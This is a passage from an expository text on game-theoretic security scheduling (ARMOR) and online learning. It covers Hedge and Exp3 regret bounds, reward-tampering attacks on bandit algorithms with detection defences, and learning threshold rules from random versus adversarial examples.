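| 2/3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 5/7 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 1 | −10 | 10 | −5 | 5 |

If the police toss a fair coin, the attacker chooses A and the police lose 7.5 on average. If they spend two thirds of their time at A, the attacker is indifferent between the terminals. ARMOR assumes that an indifferent attacker picks the target that is better for the police. Here that target is B, and the police lose 1.7 on average. The usual justification is that a tiny increase in the time at A would make the attacker strictly prefer B.

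Pita, Jain and colleagues, in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, describe how the software produces a real schedule:

1. Security experts supply the payoffs for each road or terminal. These depend on the chance of catching an attacker there, which falls in heavy traffic, and on the damage an attack would do.
2. The police list several types of attacker, each with its own payoffs and probability. One example has a 20% chance of a well-financed attacker and an 80% chance of an amateur.
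3. A program called DOBSS finds the probabilities that give the police the best expected result when each type of attacker responds optimally. It uses yes-or-no variables to mark each type's chosen target, which makes the task a mixed-integer linear program.
4. ARMOR draws a schedule from these probabilities. With two checkpoints for three roads, for instance, it might pick the two most valuable roads 70% of the time and each of the other pairs 15% of the time.
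5. Officers can require or forbid particular checkpoints, and ARMOR warns them if a change conflicts strongly with the computed probabilities.

In the largest dog-patrol game, the police had 784 possible actions and each type of attacker had eight. DOBSS solved this game for four attacker types within 80 seconds, whereas an earlier method could handle only two types within 20 minutes.

In simulations by Jain and colleagues, the police gained an average of 1.11 with three dog teams on game-theoretic schedules, but lost an average of 1.47 with six teams assigned uniformly at random. The simulated attacker responded optimally under the same payoffs used to produce the schedules, so the comparison depends on the model being right.

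Field evidence is harder to interpret. Checkpoints detected four drug offences in the 15 months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008, but the number of checkpoints also varied, and Jain and colleagues warn against drawing too many conclusions. They did not run a long trial alternating the old and new methods because they could not hold passenger numbers or geopolitics constant, and attackers might behave differently if the schedule kept changing. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues, in *Security Applications*, also object on ethical grounds that an experiment might give an airport less than the best available protection. The police found ARMOR useful enough to keep it for another ten years, but attacks are too rare to show whether it prevented any. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) says the evaluation of such systems may be "quite limited". It reports that the largest field test, by duration and number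 of officers, came later, with a system for the Los Angeles Metro.

The payoffs are a weak point because nobody can ask attackers for theirs. Jain and colleagues rely on experts' estimates, and the related system for US air marshals may need thousands or even hundreds of thousands of them. Pita, Jain and colleagues found that the computed probabilities barely changed as the share of one attacker type rose from 10% to 90%, but they did not vary the attackers' payoffs in that test.

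In the example with two terminals, if the attacker values A slightly more than the police believe, the schedule with two thirds of the time at A leads to an attack on A and a loss of 3.3 instead of 1.7. The police could instead ignore the attacker's motives and minimise their own worst-case loss by spending 5/7 of their time at A. They would then lose 2.1 on average wherever the attack came. This minimax guarantee holds even if the attacker is irrational. ARMOR's approach gives up part of that protection for a better result against the attacker it models.

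*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) raises "legitimate concerns" about whether the Stackelberg model, which assumes that the attacker observes the defender's probabilities and responds optimally, always fits. An attacker who watches for only a few days will have at best a rough estimate of those probabilities. Later designers also relaxed the assumption of perfect rationality, and *Facing Multiple Attacks in Adversarial Patrolling Games with Alarmed Targets* (2018) identifies a system for US Coast Guard patrols as one of the first deployed projects to do so. ARMOR's schedules generally performed very well in laboratory tests with human attackers, but Jain and colleagues saw room for methods that exploit predictable patterns in how people respond.

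## How can a learner limit its regret against any sequence of losses?

Online gradient descent keeps a sender's regret to at most 50 over 10,000 rounds when the sender can split traffic between two routes and see the losses on both. A learner that must pick a single arm can use the split as probabilities and draw an arm at random, which gives the same bound on average. With K arms, the standard bound for this method grows like √K. Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, presented a method called Hedge, whose bound grows only like √log K. Hedge became the basis of Exp3, the best-known method for arbitrary losses under bandit feedback.

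### Hedge: multiplying weights

Hedge needs full information. It gives each arm a weight, which starts at 1, and repeats three steps:

1. Draw an arm with probability proportional to its weight.
2. Observe the losses of all arms.
3. Multiply each arm's weight by e^(−η × its loss).

The learning rate η is a positive number that sets how strongly Hedge reacts. If η is ln 2, or about 0.69, each loss of 1 halves an arm's weight. Suppose that arm 2 loses in the first two rounds and arm 1 in the third:

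| Round | Probability of arm 1 | Arm that loses | Learner's expected loss | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 and 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 2 | 1/3 | 1 and 1/4 |
| 3 | 4/5 | 1 | 4/5 | 1/2 and 1/4 |

The learner's expected total loss is 1.63 and arm 1's total loss is 1, so the expected regret is 0.63. In round 4, the learner again chooses arm 1 with probability 2/3.

A long game needs a much smaller learning rate. For two arms and 10,000 rounds, the proof below suggests a rate of about 0.012. At that rate, a single loss on arm 2 raises the probability of choosing arm 1 only from 0.5 to 0.503. After 1,000 rounds of the running example, arm 2 has lost about 200 more times than arm 1, which raises the probability of choosing arm 1 to 0.91.

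The proof tracks the total weight of all arms, which shrinks quickly when the learner's expected loss is high but never falls below the weight of the best arm. The probability of arm a in round t is pₜ(a), and the number that Hedge uses as the arm's loss is xₜ(a).

- In round t, the total weight changes by a factor of Σₐ pₜ(a)e^(−ηxₜ(a)). Since e^(−z) ≤ 1 − z + z²/2 for every z ≥ 0, and 1 + y ≤ e^y for every y, this factor is at most exp(−η Σₐ pₜ(a)xₜ(a) + (η²/2) Σₐ pₜ(a)xₜ(a)²).
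- The total starts at K and ends no lower than the final weight of any single arm b, which is exp(−η Σₜ xₜ(b)).

Combining the two, taking logarithms and dividing by η gives, for every arm b,

Σₜ Σₐ pₜ(a)xₜ(a) − Σₜ xₜ(b) ≤ ln K / η + (η/2) Σₜ Σₐ pₜ(a)xₜ(a)².

The left side is Hedge's expected total loss minus that of arm b. If all losses lie between 0 and 1, the double sum on the right is at most T. Setting η = √(2 ln K / T) gives a regret of at most √(2T ln K), which is 118 for two arms and 10,000 rounds. A sharper inequality for numbers between 0 and 1 halves this bound to 59.

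That is close to the best possible result. According to *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice* (2014), Cover showed that the lowest worst-case regret for two arms approaches √(T/2π), or about 40 here. The optimal opponent tosses a fair coin in each round to decide which arm loses. Every learner's expected loss is then 5,000, while the arm with the smaller total loss finishes about 40 below that on average.

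Hedge's regret can also be much smaller when some arm does well. *Robust Online Learning* (2026) restates a bound of order √(L* log K) + log K, where L* is an upper limit on the best arm's total loss. With two arms, √(L* ln K) is about 8 if the best arm loses in only 100 of 10,000 rounds, compared with about 83 if L* is 10,000.

### Estimating the losses that the learner does not see

Under bandit feedback, Hedge cannot carry out its third step, because the learner sees only one loss. Treating the others as zero would favour arms that the learner rarely plays. Auer and colleagues instead divide the observed loss by the probability of having chosen that arm:

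x̂ₜ(a) = ℓₜ(a)/pₜ(a) if the learner played arm a, and 0 otherwise.

This technique is called importance weighting. Suppose the learner plays arm 2 with probability 0.2 in a round when that arm's packet would be late, which is a loss of 1. If the learner plays arm 2, it records a loss of 1/0.2 = 5. Otherwise it records 0. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over the learner's draw, 0.2 × 5 = 1, equals the true loss, even though the learner usually does not see that loss.

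The drawback is that individual estimates vary widely. If an arm has a loss of 1, the variance of its estimate is 1/p − 1, which is 1 when p is one half and 99 when p is 0.01. But large estimates are rare, as *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* points out, and this limits their effect on regret. The proof for Hedge involves the square of each estimate multiplied by the arm's probability. For arm a, the average of this product is pₜ(a) × pₜ(a) × (ℓₜ(a)/pₜ(a))² = ℓₜ(a)². The sum over all arms is at most K, whereas under full information it was at most 1. This factor of K arises because the learner sees only one arm's loss. It enters the regret bound under a square root, so the bound is only √K times larger than with full information, as *Online Learning* (2019) notes.

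### Exp3 and its proof

Exp3 stands for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". In losses, it runs as follows:

1. Start each arm with an estimated total loss of 0.
2. In each round, give each arm a probability proportional to e^(−η × its estimated total loss).
3. Draw an arm from these probabilities and observe its loss.
4. Divide that loss by the probability of the drawn arm and add the result to the arm's estimated total. Leave the other totals unchanged.

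The inequality proved for Hedge holds for any non-negative numbers, however large, so it also holds for these estimates. Three facts turn it into a bound on regret:

- The estimates in a round, each multiplied by its arm's probability, add up to exactly the loss the learner suffered. Only the drawn arm has a non-zero estimate, and multiplying by its probability undoes the division.
- The average estimate for any fixed arm is its true loss.
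- The squared estimates, each multiplied by its arm's probability, add up to at most K on average.

Averaging both sides of the inequality therefore gives

pseudo-regret ≤ ln K / η + ηTK/2.

A small η makes the first term large because the learner is slow to leave a bad arm. A large η makes the second term large because the learner overreacts to noisy estimates. The terms are equal when η = √(2 ln K / (TK)), which gives the bound that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove:

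pseudo-regret ≤ √(2TK ln K).

For the two routes, this is about 167 at T = 10,000 and 1,665 at T = 1,000,000.

The proof for Exp3 works without assuming a distribution for the losses. The inequality holds for any non-negative numbers, and the averages are over the learner's own draws, whose probabilities it knows because it chose them. The proof requires only that the opponent set each round's losses without seeing the current draw. The proof for UCB1, by contrast, relied on a bound on how far an arm's observed average could be from a fixed mean.

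Exp3 has an expected regret of at most 167 on the table of losses that gives UCB1 a regret of 4,000. If the odds are fixed, Exp3's bound is lower than UCB1's proved bound at 10,000 rounds but three times as high at a million rounds.

A learner that does not know T can use a decreasing learning rate, set to √(ln K / (tK)) in round t. This raises the regret bound to 2√(TK ln K), or about 235 over 10,000 rounds when K = 2.

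The original Exp3 used rewards and drew arms uniformly at random in a small share of its rounds. Its proof relied on an inequality that fails for large reward estimates, and the uniform draws limited the estimates by keeping every arm's probability from becoming too small. With losses, e^(−z) ≤ 1 − z + z²/2 holds for every z ≥ 0, so the uniform draws are unnecessary. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi credit Stoltz with noticing this in 2005. Auer and colleagues bounded the original algorithm's regret by 2.63√(TK ln K), which is about 310 for the two routes at 10,000 rounds.

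### An opponent that only tosses coins

Auer and colleagues derive their lower bound of √(KT)/20 from an opponent that neither watches the learner nor knows its method. It secretly picks one arm at random. In every round, that arm has a loss of 1 with probability (1 − ε)/2, and each other arm with probability (1 + ε)/2. In the version of the proof that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give, every learner's average regret is at least

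εT × (1 − 1/K − √(ε ln((1 + ε)/(1 − ε)) × T/(2K))).

With K arms, a learner with no information would play the wrong arm in a fraction 1 − 1/K of the rounds. The square-root term in the formula limits how much the learner's observations can reduce that fraction. For two arms and 10,000 rounds, the formula gives its largest regret, 8.8, at a gap of about 0.0035.

Since 8.8 is an average over random tables, at least one fixed table must give the learner an expected regret of at least 8.8. An oblivious adversary can use that table.

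The effect of bandit feedback grows with the number of arms. The table shows bounds for 10,000 rounds.

| Number of arms | Hedge, √(2T ln K) | Exp3, √(2TK ln K) | Lower bound for bandits, √(KT)/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 118 | 167 | 7 |
| 10 | 215 | 679 | 16 |
| 100 | 303 | 3,035 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 372 | 11,754 | 158 |

With 1,000 arms, Exp3's regret bound exceeds 10,000, the most any learner could lose, so it guarantees nothing. Hedge's bound is still less than 4% of the number of rounds.

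In 2009, Audibert and Bubeck removed the factor of √(ln K) that separates Exp3's regret bound from the lower bound. Their method, INF, replaces Exp3's exponential function of the estimated loss with a power function. A later variant, Tsallis-INF, also performs well when the losses are drawn from a fixed distribution.

Gerchinovitz and Lattimore (2016) prove in *Refined Lower Bounds for Adversarial Bandits* that worst-case regret under bandit feedback does not improve even if one arm is the best in every round. Under full information, such an arm does allow a smaller regret bound, because the learner can compare all the arms in each round.

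### Why a good average is not enough

The bound of 167 limits Exp3's regret averaged over its random draws, and some runs can be much worse. When an arm's probability is 0.01, a loss of 1 adds 100 to its estimated total. An unlucky series of such draws can make Exp3 neglect a good arm for a long time. Auer and colleagues calculate that, in their original version, each estimate can have a variance of order √T. This adds up to order T^(3/2) over T rounds, so the regret might be as large as T^(3/4). Ignoring constants, this is 1,000 at T = 10,000, compared with 100 for √T.

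Exp3.P is designed to keep regret low with high probability. It uses rewards, and in every round it adds a bonus of β/p to each arm's estimated reward, where p is the arm's current probability of being played and β is a small constant. With losses, the equivalent is to subtract β/p from each arm's estimated loss. Rarely played arms get the largest bonuses because their estimates are the least reliable. With high probability, an arm's estimated total reward is then at most slightly below its true total, so a good arm cannot look very bad for long. UCB1's bonus is optimistic in the same way, but the bonus in Exp3.P covers errors caused by the learner's own random draws, so it does not require each arm's reward distribution to stay fixed. Exp3.P also keeps a small amount of uniform exploration.

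Let δ be the acceptable probability of failure. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of Exp3.P is at most 5.15√(TK ln(K/δ)). For the two routes, with 10,000 rounds and a 1% chance of failure, the bound is about 1,676, ten times the average bound for Exp3. In *Explore no more*, Neu (2015) reduced the constant to 2√2, which gives about 921. Neu's method, Exp3-IX, divides each observed loss by p + γ instead of p. This slightly underestimates losses but prevents any estimate from exceeding 1/γ. It also needs no forced exploration, which can add a lot of regret when many arms are bad.

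High-probability bounds are also useful against an adaptive adversary, which reacts to the learner's earlier choices, because low pseudo-regret does not then imply low expected regret. A version of the Exp3.P bound holds for every δ at once, so Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi can average it over all δ to bound expected regret. The resulting bound holds against an adaptive adversary and is about 776 for the two routes over 10,000 rounds.

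Some of this extra regret is unavoidable. Gerchinovitz and Lattimore show that no method can guarantee regret below order √(KT log(1/δ)) with probability 1 − δ. They also find that keeping expected regret low makes it harder to avoid high regret in individual runs. Any method whose expected regret is of order √(KT) must, on some table of losses, have regret of order √(KT) × log(1/δ) with probability at least δ/2.

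Against an oblivious adversary, a method of Audibert and Bubeck attains the rate √(KT log(1/δ)). Bacchiocchi, Cesari and Colomboni (2026) prove in *An Efficient Minimax-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial m-Set Bandits* that an adaptive adversary can force √(KT log(K/δ)) when δ is small and T is large, which matches the known upper bound. With 100 arms and a 1% chance of failure, the adaptive rate is higher by a factor of √2. Their adversary slightly lowers the losses of about K/32 of the arms, and stops doing so for an arm once the learner has played it 4T/K times. The learner can get the lower losses in at most T/8 rounds, while always playing an arm that kept them would give them in all T rounds. The learner is unlikely to find and use up every such arm in time.

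### When every single arm does badly

All of these guarantees compare the learner with the best single arm, which may do badly. When the two routes jam in alternate rounds, a sender who stays on one route loses 5,000, so the Exp3 guarantee only limits the expected loss to 5,167, even though a sender who switched routes at the right times would lose nothing.

One remedy is to compare the learner with better rules. In bandits with expert advice, each of N experts recommends an arm in every round, and regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best expert. An expert can be any rule, such as "arm 2 in odd rounds and arm 1 in even rounds". Auer and colleagues adapted Exp3 to this problem and called the result Exp4. It keeps a weight for each expert and plays each arm with probability equal to the share of the total weight belonging to the experts that recommend it. After each round,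 it updates each expert's weight using the estimated loss of the arm that expert recommended.

Exp4 thus learns from one observation about every expert that recommended the chosen arm, and its pseudo-regret is at most √(2TK ln N). With four experts, two that always choose the same route and two that alternate between routes, the bound is 235. When the routes jam alternately, one of the alternating experts loses nothing, so the learner's expected loss falls from about 5,000 to at most 235.

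The regret bound depends on N only through its logarithm, so the pool of experts can be very large. For example, there are 2²⁴, or almost 17 million, ways to assign one of two routes to each hour of the day. If each one is an expert, the regret bound against the best of them is 816 over 10,000 rounds. Keeping a separate weight for each would take a lot of computation, however. The best expert in a pool may still do badly, and a larger pool raises the bound.

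Chase, Ito and Mehalel (2025), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice*, proved that the optimal expected regret is of order √(TK log(N/K)). The upper bound was already known from *Multiarmed Bandits With Limited Expert Advice* (2013), which studied learners that can consult only some of the experts in each round. The best previous general lower bound, which Slivkins also reports, was of order √(TK log N / log K). Seldin and Lugosi proved it in 2016 and conjectured that it was the optimal rate. The two rates differ only by a constant for two arms, but with many arms the gap could reach a factor of order √(log K). Two later papers proved the higher lower bound only for learners that choose an arm without using the current round's advice. Chase and colleagues proved it without that restriction, which refuted the conjecture.

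Their proof groups the arms into about K/2 pairs. In every round, exactly one arm of each pair has a loss of 1. Each expert recommends arms from only one pair and is right half the time, except for one special expert who is right with probability ½ + ε. Playing either arm of a pair reveals the losses of both, so the learner has full information about that pair's experts. With about 2N/K experts per pair, the learner needs on the order of log(N/K)/ε² rounds to tell whether the special expert is among them. It has to repeat this for a substantial share of the pairs, which takes on the order of K log(N/K)/ε² rounds. If ε is of order √(K log(N/K)/T), the game ends before the learner has found the right pair, and the regret is of order εT = √(TK log(N/K)).

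Chase and colleagues prove this for N ≥ 2K and T ≥ K ln(N/K). Their adversary is adaptive because it changes the advice for a pair only after the learner has played one of that pair's arms. They conjecture that an oblivious adversary can force the same regret.

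## How do methods built for fixed odds fail when the odds are manipulated?

A learner that relies on fixed odds keeps its regret low by rarely testing arms that look bad. This becomes a weakness if the odds change or somebody falsifies the losses the learner sees.

### A change after testing stops

Suppose a learner tries each of the two arms 100 times, then commits to the one with the lower observed average loss for the remaining 9,800 rounds. If the expected losses stay at 0.4 for arm 1 and 0.6 for arm 2, the trials of arm 2 add 100 × 0.2 = 20 to the learner's regret. The learner commits to the wrong arm in about one game in 500, so its regret is almost always about 20.

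Now suppose that the averages swap after round 200, just after the learner has committed to arm 1. The expected total losses are:

- Learner: 100 × 0.4 + 100 × 0.6 + 9,800 × 0.6 = 5,980
- Arm 2: 200 × 0.6 + 9,800 × 0.4 = 4,040

The regret is about 1,940, almost a hundred times as high as before.

A more careful learner could at least notice that arm 1 had become worse. If instead arm 1 stayed at 0.4 and arm 2 improved from 0.6 to 0.2 after round 200, every loss the learner saw would still look normal. The learner would lose 4,020, compared with 2,080 for always playing arm 2, so its regret would again be 1,940. It could discover the change only by trying arm 2 again, but avoiding arm 2 is how it kept its regret at 20 when the odds were fixed.

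Learners that never stop testing face a milder form of the same problem. At the Lai–Robbins rate, a learner in round 5,000 waits about 420 rounds between tries of arm 2, and this wait grows in proportion to the number of rounds played. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, proved that a learner with low regret under fixed odds cannot avoid such delays. They measure regret against a strategy that always plays the currently best arm, which is a stricter benchmark than the best single arm. They divide the game into equal blocks and let an inferior arm become the best one during a single block. A learner that rarely tries this arm will hardly try it at all in some blocks, so it will probably miss a change there. If its regret without any change is R, its regret with a badly timed change is at least of order T/R, or T/log T for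 a learner with logarithmic regret. No method can keep its regret below order √T in both cases.

In one simulation, old data also delayed a learner. Arms 1, 2 and 3 had average losses of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6, except that arm 3's average loss was 0.1 between rounds 3,000 and 5,000. UCB1 found the improvement quickly because it had tried arm 3 so rarely that its allowance for uncertainty about that arm was still large. After arm 3 became worse again, UCB1 took a very long time to return to arm 1, because nearly 2,000 good results kept its running average of arm 3's losses low.

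### Tampering with the reported losses

The routes' odds can also stay fixed while an attacker falsifies the reports. Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, place an attacker between the environment and the learner. In losses, each round runs as follows:

1. The learner picks an arm, and the environment draws its loss.
2. The attacker sees the arm and the loss, and may change the loss that the learner will see.
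3. The learner sees only the changed loss, but suffers the real one.

The attacker wants the learner to play an inferior "target arm" in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The size of the attack is the total amount by which the attacker changes the losses.

Let arm 2 be the target. Whenever the learner plays arm 1, the attacker reports two thirds of the punctual packets as late, so arm 1 appears to be late 80% of the time. The attacker doesn't change the reports on arm 2. To the learner, this looks like an ordinary problem with average losses of 0.8 and 0.6, and a good learner will settle on arm 2. The attacker raises the reported loss by an average of 0.4 each time the learner plays arm 1.

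| Learner under attack | Rounds | Plays of arm 1 | Total tampering | Real regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1, estimated from equal indices | 10,000 | 310 | 124 | 1,938 |
| UCB1, estimated from equal indices | 1,000,000 | 655 | 262 | 199,869 |
| Exp3, from its regret bound | 10,000 | at most 833 | at most 333 | at least 1,833 |
| Exp3, from its regret bound | 1,000,000 | at most 8,326 | at most 3,330 | at least 198,335 |

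The attack requires few changes because the attacker alters a reward only when the learner tries an arm other than the target. A good learner such as UCB1 does this less and less often, since it is designed to avoid arms that look bad. Making the target look better instead would require a change in nearly every round.

This version of the attack requires the attacker to know the true averages. Jun and colleagues showed how to do without that knowledge. Their attacker raises the reported losses of each other arm just enough to keep that arm's average above the target's by a safety margin, which covers errors in the attacker's estimates. Against UCB, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the learner plays the target in at least

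T − (K − 1)(2 + 9σ² ln T / Δ₀²)

rounds, where σ measures the noise in the losses and Δ₀ is an extra margin that the attacker chooses. For two arms, 10,000 rounds and σ = Δ₀ = ½, that is all but about 85 rounds. The total tampering is of order log T.

They proved a similar result for ε-greedy, a rule that usually plays the arm with the best average but picks an arm at random with a small probability. If that probability falls in proportion to 1/t, tampering of order log T is again enough. In their simulation with two arms, ε-greedy played the inferior arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack, and in 6 without it. In both cases it rarely played the arm that looked worse, because with a probability of 1/t it makes only about five random tries of each arm in 10,000 rounds. UCB played the inferior arm in all but 2 of 10 million rounds under attack, and in 156 without it.

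An attack on UCB needs even less total change if the attacker can make very large individual changes. In *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020), the attacker makes an arm look so bad that the learner hardly ever returns to it. After c tries, the version of UCB used there gives an arm an allowance of 3σ√(ln T / c). To outweigh this, the attacker has to raise the arm's average loss by about Δ + 3σ√(ln T / c), a total change of cΔ + 3σ√(c ln T) over the c tries. The total is smallest when c is 1, and it then grows only like √(log T). For the two routes with σ = ½, it is about 4.8 at 10,000 rounds and 5.8 at a million. Zuo also proved that no attack on UCB can succeed with a total change of less than order √(log T). Against ε-greedy the minimum is of order log T, because that rule keeps making random tries however bad an arm looks. However, the smallest attack on UCB would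 report a packet's loss as 4.8 or more, and a system that accepts only 0 or 1 would reject it.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, restate the general rule behind these results. If a method's regret is R when nobody tampers, an attacker can force regret proportional to T with total tampering of order R. A learner with lower regret therefore takes less tampering to mislead. They also stress the importance of the attacker seeing the chosen arm. An attacker who had to act before the choice would need to falsify arm 1's loss in every round. In the two-route example, this would raise the total tampering from 124 to about 4,000.

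A method designed for arbitrary losses does not solve the problem. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) proves that an attacker can mislead any such method with sublinear regret while making total changes to the losses that grow only sublinearly with the number of rounds. Exp3's guarantee still holds, but only for the losses the learner sees. In the example, Exp3 does nearly as well as the arm that looks best in the false reports, which is the slower route.

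### Attackers with less control

Few attackers can rewrite every report. A restaurant, for example, can post reviews from fake accounts but cannot edit those written by its competitors' customers. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, therefore studied an attacker that can only add records, each with a valid rating. A batch of bad fake ratings raises both an arm's average loss and its recorded number of tries. The higher count shrinks the allowance that would otherwise lead UCB to try the arm again. The researchers tested the attack on ten films from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, with the least popular film as the target. UCB chose that film in 99.68% of a million rounds. When they added the same number of fake ratings at random times, the share was 0.02%, so the attack depends heavily on timing.

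The attacker may not even need access while the learner is running, because many systems start with historical data. In *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026), the attacker can only add fake records to this data. In the paper's experiments, UCB then chose the target in every round after deployment, although all later feedback was genuine. The number of fake records needed depends on the target's real ratings. If these are close to the worst possible, genuine feedback gradually dilutes the fake praise, and the number must grow like T^(2/3)(K log T)^(1/3) for K films and T rounds. For ten films and a million rounds, the leading term of the paper's formula is about 124,000 fake records, two thirds of which praise the target. A target with better real ratings needs far fewer, of order K log T.

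Other attacks don't change the reports. In *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2020), the attacker swaps the chosen arm for another. If a third route is late 80% of the time, the attacker can divert arm 1's packets to it, making arm 1 look worse than arm 2 without falsifying any arrival times. This takes only order log T diversions against UCB, but it cannot make the learner settle on the worst arm, because there is no worse arm to which the attacker can divert the other arms' packets. *Learning to Attack* (2026) instead alters the context, which is the information a learner sees before each choice. With a budget of 200 over 5,000 rounds, the attack caused a regret of 673, and it was 2.8 times as effective as earlier attacks.

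Some problems are naturally resistant to falsified rewards. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) studies learners that estimate the value of many actions from shared features, so falsifying the results of one action also affects the estimates for others. It gives a test, which involves solving an optimization problem, for identifying environments where no attack can succeed with a sublinear amount of tampering.

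### What monitoring can repair

These failures come from three broken assumptions: that averages do not change, that draws are independent, and that the learner sees the real losses.

Monitoring works best against changes in an arm's average reward. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds two parts to an ordinary bandit method. A schedule of forced tries keeps collecting data on every arm, or on a smaller set of actions that would reveal a change. A detector splits each arm's record at every possible point and checks whether the averages before and after differ by more than chance would explain. If they do, the learner discards its data and starts again.

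Suppose the learner must try arm 2 once every 40 rounds. If nothing changes, these 250 tries add 50 to its regret over 10,000 rounds. If arm 2 improves and the detector needs 30 new results to confirm it, the learner reacts after about 1,200 rounds, whereas a learner committed to arm 1 would never react. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026) combines detection and restarts for arms that keep evolving even when nobody plays them. The method's regret is of order √(KMT log T), where K is the number of arms, M is the number of periods with stable odds, and T is the number of rounds. With two arms and one change in 10,000 rounds, that is about 607, ignoring constants.

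A learner does not need forced tries if every relevant change affects what it already observes. *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (2026) uses this to keep regret logarithmic, for a restricted class of changes, in a controller that learns about the system it controls. Similarly, a learner playing only arm 1 could detect the swap of the two routes from arm 1's losses, but it could not detect a change in which only arm 2 improved.

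Gerogiannis and colleagues' guarantee covers only changes in the odds that are large enough to detect and far enough apart in time. Random changes may meet these conditions, but an opponent who knows how the detector works can make smaller changes, or change the odds again before the detector has enough data.

Dependence between draws is a different problem, because the long-run averages may never change. Suppose that each route's delays come in spells of 100 rounds, during which all of its packets are late or none are. Arm 1 is still late 40% of the time overall and arm 2 60%. The learner that tests each route for 100 rounds in a row sees only one spell of each. If it breaks ties with a coin toss, it commits to the wrong route 40% of the time, and its expected regret rises from about 24 to 804. A detector designed for independent draws would make matters worse by treating each new spell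 as a change. The learner needs data from many spells, and 100 spells would take the entire game. Weaker dependence does less harm. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) extends a guarantee for independent contexts to contexts that each depend on the one before.

A learner can check for dishonest reports, but some attacks escape detection. Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, describe a test that computes a confidence interval for an arm's average after each of its tries and raises an alarm if the intervals have no point in common. The probability of a false alarm over the whole game is at most δ, which the learner chooses. The test can detect most earlier attacks because they suddenly make an arm look much worse than its first results did. Whether an attack on UCB1 can avoid detection depends on the arms'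 averages and on the very first result, which the attacker leaves unchanged. For some randomised learners, a stealthy attack almost always succeeds.

If an attacker falsifies two thirds of arm 1's punctual reports from the first round onward, the reports look exactly like those of an honest route that is late 80% of the time, so no test of the reports alone can reveal the attack. To detect it, the learner would need another source, such as the recipients' own records of arrival times.

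A learner can also try to tolerate tampering without detecting it, though its success depends largely on whether it knows a limit on the total amount of tampering. Liu and Lai's defence keeps pseudo-regret within a constant multiple of the larger of log T and a known limit on the number of swapped actions. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) also assumes the learner knows the limit. It warns that an attacker can save its tampering for rounds in which the learner draws a rarely played action, because importance weighting magnifies any change to that action's loss.

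*A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) explains how not knowing the limit on tampering affects a learner. In linear bandits, where each arm's average reward is a weighted sum of d features, a learner with the usual regret of order d√T on honest data can suffer regret proportional to T after tampering of only about √T. If it knew the limit, its regret under the same amount of tampering could still grow more slowly than T.

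## What can be learned from random data but not from an opponent?

With a fixed number of arms, a randomised learner's regret per round shrinks towards zero even in a hostile environment, though more slowly than on random data. But Hedge's bound of √(2T ln K) gives no guarantee when the learner competes with infinitely many options. For some infinite sets of options, a learner can make almost no mistakes on random data, but no learner can do better than guessing against an opponent.

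### Learning a cut-off from random examples

Suppose a learner must predict whether a customer will refuse a price. In each round it sees a price x between 0 and 1, predicts a label of 1 for a refusal or 0 for a purchase, and then sees the true label. Each wrong prediction adds a loss of 1. The learner competes with all threshold rules, each of which assigns 1 to every x above its cut-off and 0 to every other x. These rules serve as the arms. The true label reveals the loss of every rule, so the learner has full information.

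Suppose the customer has a fixed maximum price and the prices offered are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. A simple learner sets its cut-off at the highest price the customer has accepted so far, so it errs only on prices between that cut-off and the customer's maximum. After n examples, its error rate exceeds ε only if none of the examples fell in the range just below the maximum that has probability ε. The chance of that is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). For an error rate of 1% or less with 99% confidence, 461 examples are enough. In general, the number needed is about 1/ε times the natural logarithm of one over the acceptable probability of failure.

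Over 10,000 rounds, the same learner's expected number of mistakes is at most about 9.8. It errs in round t only if the new price is the highest acceptable one so far. The probability of this is at most 1/t, because all orderings of t independent draws are equally likely. Adding these probabilities, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10,000, gives the bound.

### An opponent that halves the interval

Now let an opponent choose both the prices and the answers. It keeps track of the interval of cut-offs that fit all its answers so far. In each round it presents the midpoint of that interval, works out what a deterministic learner will predict, and gives the opposite answer. Each answer rules out half of the interval but never all of it. The predictions in this example are arbitrary:

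| Round | Price | Prediction | True label | Cut-offs that still fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 1 | 0 | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.6875 | 1 | 0 | 0.6875 to 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.71875 | 0 | 1 | 0.6875 to 0.71875 |

The learner has made five mistakes, yet a customer with a maximum of 0.7 would have given these answers. After 10,000 rounds, the learner has made 10,000 mistakes and some threshold rule has made none.

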